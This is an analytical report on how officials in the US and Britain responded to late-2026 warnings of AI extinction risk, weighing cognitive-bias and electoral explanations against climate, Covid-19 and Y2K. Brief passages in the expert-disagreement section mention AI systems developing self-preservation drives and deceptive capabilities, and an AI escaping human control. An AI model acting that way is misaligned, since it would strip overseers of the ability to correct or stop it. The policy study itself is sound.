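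Hickenlooper spoke frankly about the political advantages, calling the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election and saying that a committee could help make Democrats the party Americans trusted on AI. He listed dangers including lost jobs, high energy bills, war, blackouts and terrorism. He did not use the word "extinction", although the danger Coxon had described was losing control of self-improving AI.

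Van Hollen replied by publishing his own plan on November 23. He wanted mandatory independent evaluations of the leading companies, legal liability for the risks they created, and a joint committee of House and Senate members. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, quotes his answer to colleagues who might find the problem too big: "We cannot be paralyzed by the scale of the task at hand." The plan would let existing committees keep their own oversight of AI, which may have been meant to reassure members who feared losing influence.

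### Burnham's call for human control

On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", whose members would commit to human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham also announced he would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

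Burnham went further than Sunak, who had said three years earlier that nobody needed to lose sleep over losing control of AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come before British legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Sunak had also put international agreement first. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a G20 compact could cover the countries that matter most. But because the United States is a member, a compact will be hard to agree while Trump opposes new limits.

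### December 2026: Plans for the next Congress

Some American politicians were asking for much stronger measures by December. Sanders declared a national emergency over AI, which had no legal force because only the president can declare one. He repeated his call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and asked whether members of Congress would "wake up fast enough".

On December 6 Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she presented the pause as an urgent matter of national security, the same reason Trump and Johnson had given for opposing a slowdown. Stopping chip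 sales would in principle answer part of their objection, since it would slow China too.

Slotkin also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy created in 1946. That committee oversaw both military and civilian uses of nuclear technology and had unusual power over legislation. The model is imperfect because critics accused the committee's members of promoting the nuclear industry as well as supervising it, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

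In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer joined Moran in launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the risks of advanced AI. A caucus is informal and can build support for bills but cannot pass them. Whitesides rejected the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

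Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would accept a pause if it was "truly global", included China and let each side check that the others were complying. He thought this unlikely and favoured strong regulation in democracies, combined with export controls to slow China down. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, replied that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws meant to regulate them. He doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it" and wanted the president and cabinet to act instead. Like Cruz, Massie distrusted the companies, but he complained that regulation would be too weak.

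The bills were still in committee in early December. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats from January, so even if all of them agreed, they would need at least four Republican votes to pass most laws. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House.

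## Climate, pandemics and AI compared: What each bias explains

Almost any official who did too little can look complacent, dismissive, indifferent to large numbers or worried about an election. All four explanations will therefore seem to fit a single failure. A better test is whether they predict which officials act, and when. Each one implies something that the record could contradict:

- If normalcy bias matters, officials with recent experience of a similar danger should act earlier than others.
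- If officials use the absurdity heuristic, they should dismiss warnings that sound strange, and new evidence should change few minds.
- If officials are insensitive to scope, their response should barely grow as the stated stakes grow.
- If electoral horizons matter, politicians should avoid costly measures as an election approaches and do more where they expect credit soon.

The table compares these predictions with what officials did in the three cases.

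| Explanation | Climate | Pandemics | AI | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | No test, because nobody had lived through man-made climate change | Fairly good fit, since places with SARS deaths tended to act sooner on Covid-19 | Little to test, because AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster | Past outbreaks also left laws, laboratories and better evidence |
| Absurdity heuristic | Poor fit, since officials mostly objected to cost and uncertainty | No test, because pandemics sounded ordinary | Mixed, since new evidence moved some officials and not others | Most outlandish claims are false |
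| Scope insensitivity | Unclear, because early warnings seldom gave death tolls | Possible fit, since forecasts of tens of millions of deaths brought little money | Possible fit, since extinction warnings led mainly to testing and reporting rules | The gravest forecasts were also among the least certain |
| Electoral horizons | Possible fit, since the costs would come decades before most of the benefits | Good fit in some countries, where leaders kept restrictions looser near elections | Mixed, since Democrats put off action until 2027 but Trump cannot run again | Industry lobbying and rivalry with other countries |

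Several cells in the table contain no real test of the bias. The most informative evidence comes from Covid-19 and from the change in Congress's response to AI between 2023 and 2026. Covid-19 is informative because many governments faced the same virus within weeks of each other.

### Experience of SARS and the timing of elections

In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) studied how quickly 142 countries closed schools and workplaces, cancelled events and restricted travel as their cases rose. Governments reacted more strongly to rising cases if their countries had recorded SARS deaths in 2003. In those countries, the link between cases and action was 65% stronger for cancelling public events and 195% stronger for closing workplaces. The pattern also held outside Asia. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* also associates experience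 of SARS with better results against Covid-19.

Laws and laboratories left over from SARS could explain much of this, but they cannot easily explain the public's behaviour. In late January 2020, when most countries had no known cases, people in the ten places outside mainland China that had SARS deaths searched Google for "SARS" five times as much as people elsewhere. Memory of SARS therefore probably played some part, at least among the public. But most of those places are in Asia, where people had other reasons to follow news from China.

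Experience of earlier epidemics was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response to Covid-19. *Why were some countries more successful than others* identifies groups of countries that had this experience and still lost many years of life, and others that did well without it. Mainland China had experienced SARS but at first responded more slowly than Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore, according to *Effective COVID-19 Control*.

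The evidence on elections has a cleaner design. *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2021) compares leaders who could run again with leaders barred by term limits. Those who could run imposed weaker restrictions when an election was nearer, and the difference came mainly from measures likely to hurt the economy. The two groups presumably have much the same psychology, so incentives are a more likely cause than cognitive bias.

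Approaching elections may not delay precautions everywhere. *Elections and Policies* (2023) found that governments relaxed lockdowns before elections mainly in poorer, less democratic countries and those where people trusted each other less. In Italian and Spanish regions, politicians who could run again were slightly more likely to tighten restrictions than those who could not. Voters who fear a virus may reward a lockdown, so an approaching election can also encourage precautions.

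Electoral horizons cannot directly explain Trump's opposition to AI limits, because the US Constitution bars him from a third term. They may explain more about Congress. The Democrats could not have passed a law in 2026, but they will control both chambers from January 2027, with almost two years until the next election. If electoral horizons matter, the Democrats can be expected to push their most costly proposals in 2027 and become more cautious in 2028.

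### Strange claims and large numbers

AI is the best test of the absurdity heuristic, because the central claim hardly changed while the evidence grew. In 2023 a White House press secretary joked when a reporter asked about everyone on Earth dying. By September 2026 dozens of members of Congress wanted action, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent hacks by AI agents as evidence. Officials who judged the claim only by its strangeness would have had no reason to change their minds. But three years of repetition had also made the claim sound less strange, so the evidence may not fully explain the change.

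The response to ozone depletion also counts against the heuristic. The idea that spray cans could destroy part of the upper atmosphere must have sounded odd in 1974, yet the United States banned most CFC sprays within four years. Pandemics sounded plausible, but officials still let their stocks of masks run down.

The historical record is a poor test of scope insensitivity. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths, and no government's response to it has been even close to proportionately large. But experts also disagree far more about the chance of extinction, and an official who thinks it very unlikely could reasonably spend less on it. To isolate the effect of scale, a researcher would need warnings of similarly likely disasters with different death tolls. Toma and Bell's randomised experiment, in which US federal staff were insensitive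 to scale, comes closer to this.

### Three statements about AI

Officials' own words rarely show which explanation is right. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that on September 21, 2026, Trump insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon and brought up "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'". He may simply have found the idea absurd. He may also have been discounting the warning because similar ones had failed, which is sensible if the same people made them. The remark could also be strategic. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can oppose any slowdown as dangerous by treating American leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

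Discounting AI warnings because of past false alarms is hard to justify, because too little time has passed to show whether the best-known recent warnings are wrong. Hinton considered a 10% chance of extinction within a decade reasonable. If that risk were spread evenly, there would be about a 97% chance of getting through any three years safely, so a few quiet years are almost no evidence about whether Hinton is right. If Trump meant climate scientists, their record is weak evidence about AI researchers. According to Basu, Trump has also used the word "hoax" for climate change, his impeachments and the rising cost of living. Someone who dismisses such different claims in the same way is probably not weighing the evidence for each.

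The senior House Democrat who said that such extreme predictions undermine a person's credibility may also have been using the absurdity heuristic. But the lawmaker supported a committee to study AI, as a sensible doubter would when a precaution is cheap. Strategy is a less likely explanation, because the lawmaker spoke anonymously and could not expect credit from voters.

In 2016 the Obama administration concluded that fears of superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. The simplest explanation is that officials followed the prevailing expert forecast, which now looks much too slow but was reasonable to rely on at the time. One could also call the conclusion normalcy bias, since officials assumed that AI would remain limited for a long time, or it could have been a way to avoid burdening a promising industry.

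Seeing what officials do when one thing changes would help explain why they react to warnings as they do. More statements from them would not settle the question. An official who is discounting unreliable warnings should take them more seriously after the warners make several correct predictions. A strategic official should change position when the political rewards change, even if the evidence does not. An official who finds the claim absurd should not change position in either case.

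### Party, country and public opinion

Normalcy bias might make all officials somewhat less worried than they should be, but a bias that all humans share cannot by itself explain why they disagree. Reactions to the warnings of September 2026 differed sharply between the American parties, and between American and EU officials. Even Trump's administration was quietly divided over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

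The public has also divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Human psychology did not change in three years, and both groups could see the same news. People may instead have followed their party's leaders, or trusted AI companies less as those companies grew closer to Trump.

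Defenders of the bias account can reply that partisanship is itself a source of bias. The aid officials who misread data on minimum wages, for example, did so partly because of their political views. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it give up their original claim that inaction comes from a general human inability to imagine catastrophe. They attribute it instead to loyalty, which can lead people to exaggerate a danger as easily as to dismiss it.

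Public concern also complicates the electoral explanation, which assumes that voters will not reward prevention. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about the pace, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. In an October AP-NORC poll, described in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too fast.

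In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The political scientist Matt Levendusky saw "real potential rewards to either party" in these results, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. Politicians could benefit politically as soon as a law passed, before anyone knew whether it prevented harm. Short electoral horizons might therefore encourage quick and visible laws, whether or not they work.

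Concern does not always decide votes, however. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. In a message test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, so they had no obvious motive to play down the appeal of warnings. The survey and the message test both predate the warnings of September 2026 and the November election, in which AI mattered to many voters.

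Vivid warnings can still make people more afraid of a catastrophe. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

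These experiments weaken the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from existing problems. They also suggest that politicians have a reason to concentrate on those problems, because voters care about them more. This preference need not be a bias, since present harms are certain and someone who thinks extinction unlikely can reasonably worry more about losing a job. A reaction to a headline may also fade long before an election.

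Public concern has not risen steadily, either. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was still 52% in June 2026. A politician reading those figures would have seen widespread concern but no growing pressure to act.

### How much AI experts disagree

Officials had firmer evidence about pandemics and climate change than they have about extinction from AI. Pandemics had happened many times, so planners could estimate their frequency and death tolls. Scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide since the 1950s and understood the basic physics of warming, although they disagreed about how fast it would happen. For extinction from AI, officials have neither past cases nor an accepted theory to go on.

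Experts are correspondingly divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. Respondents fell into two broad groups. One saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

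The survey respondents who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. Field suggests that better explanations of the basic ideas might help. But people who already worry are more likely to read that research, so it may not have caused their concern. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and AI has improved greatly since they answered.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts answered its survey over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no new precautions. Their average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%.

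"Catastrophic" in that survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. If a life is valued at $7 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $7 trillion, 70 times the financial threshold, and extinction would be thousands of times worse than that. An official who reads that experts see a 20% chance of catastrophe could easily think they mean extinction. Using one word for such different outcomes also makes it harder for officials to respond in proportion.

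Estimates of extinction itself are lower and vary more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, so both groups might answer differently now.

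This disagreement matters for some precautions but not others. Suppose a $1 billion testing programme would remove a tenth of the danger. At Posner's deliberately low $50,000 per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $400 trillion, so the programme would be worth buying if the chance of extinction exceeded 0.0025%. Both groups' estimates are far above that. If the same reduction required a $1 trillion pause, the threshold would be 2.5%, so the specialists should support the pause and the superforecasters should oppose it.

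At $7 million per life, the threshold for the pause falls to about 0.02%, and both groups should support it. The argument would then depend on whether a pause would remove a tenth of the danger, especially if China carried on. Officials therefore cannot cite expert disagreement to justify refusing to pay for cheap testing, but those who oppose a pause may have a reasonable case.

### Cases chosen because the harm came

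Climate change and Covid-19 are popular examples of ignored warnings partly because the warnings came true. Suppose officials receive ten true warnings and 90 false ones, and ignore 80% of each. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that officials ignored eight warnings out of ten, and may conclude that they could not recognize danger. But the officials also ignored 72 false warnings, so 90% of the warnings they ignored were false.

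These officials' fault is that they cannot tell true warnings from false ones. The historian could not discover this by studying only disasters. A fairer study would list warnings as people made them and follow every one, including failures such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Nobody yet knows whether the warnings about AI are true, and comparing them only with climate change and Covid-19, where the warnings proved true, makes them look more certain than they are.

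Some warnings are hard to classify even afterwards. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Experts feared that this fault, known as Y2K, would disrupt banks, power supplies and air traffic. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparations, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. When the date came, the problems were minor, such as late Medicare payments and double billing by some credit card companies.

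The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort to prepare for Y2K had been justified. The economist Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious failures either. Many small businesses fixed faults as they appeared. Both sides were defending earlier positions, since the committee had promoted the preparations and Quiggin had publicly doubted them in 1999.

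Italy is not a perfect comparison. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) notes that large Italian and Spanish companies had worked on the problem even though their governments said less about it. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies sent repairs to customers worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that embarrassment had kept many people abroad from reporting faults, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His committee still admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

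Bayes' rule shows how much this dispute matters. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to Y2K having been a serious danger. If American repairs had a 95% chance of averting such a danger, a quiet New Year in the United States lowers that probability only to 49%. A quiet New Year in an unprepared country is stronger evidence against a serious danger. If such a danger would have left that country only a 30% chance of escaping trouble, the probability falls to 23%. If repairs made abroad raised that chance to 70%, the probability falls only to 41%.

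Y2K also fits poorly with the idea that officials cannot take an unprecedented danger seriously. Quiggin attributes the spending largely to fear of blame. Anyone who recommended waiting for faults to appear stood to gain little by being right and risked being blamed for a disaster, while anyone who recommended repairs could credit them if nothing happened. Fear of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, particularly in the United States. The deadline was also fixed and close, so decision-makers expected to still be in their jobs when the results arrived. Officials deciding about climate change, a future pandemic or AI have had no such date.

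Successful prevention can make people less likely to trust later warnings. The Conversation notes that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists cite Y2K as proof that people should not trust experts. Governments made this easier by not checking whether Y2K spending had been worthwhile. Quiggin found that neither Australia nor the United States published a proper comparison of costs and benefits.

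Measuring the danger of the Y2K bug directly would have been more useful than arguing about the outcome. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 suggested a rate of only 0.001%, but by then organisations had already spent most of the money. If they had tested large samples of chips a year earlier, they could have repaired the important systems and left many of the others alone.
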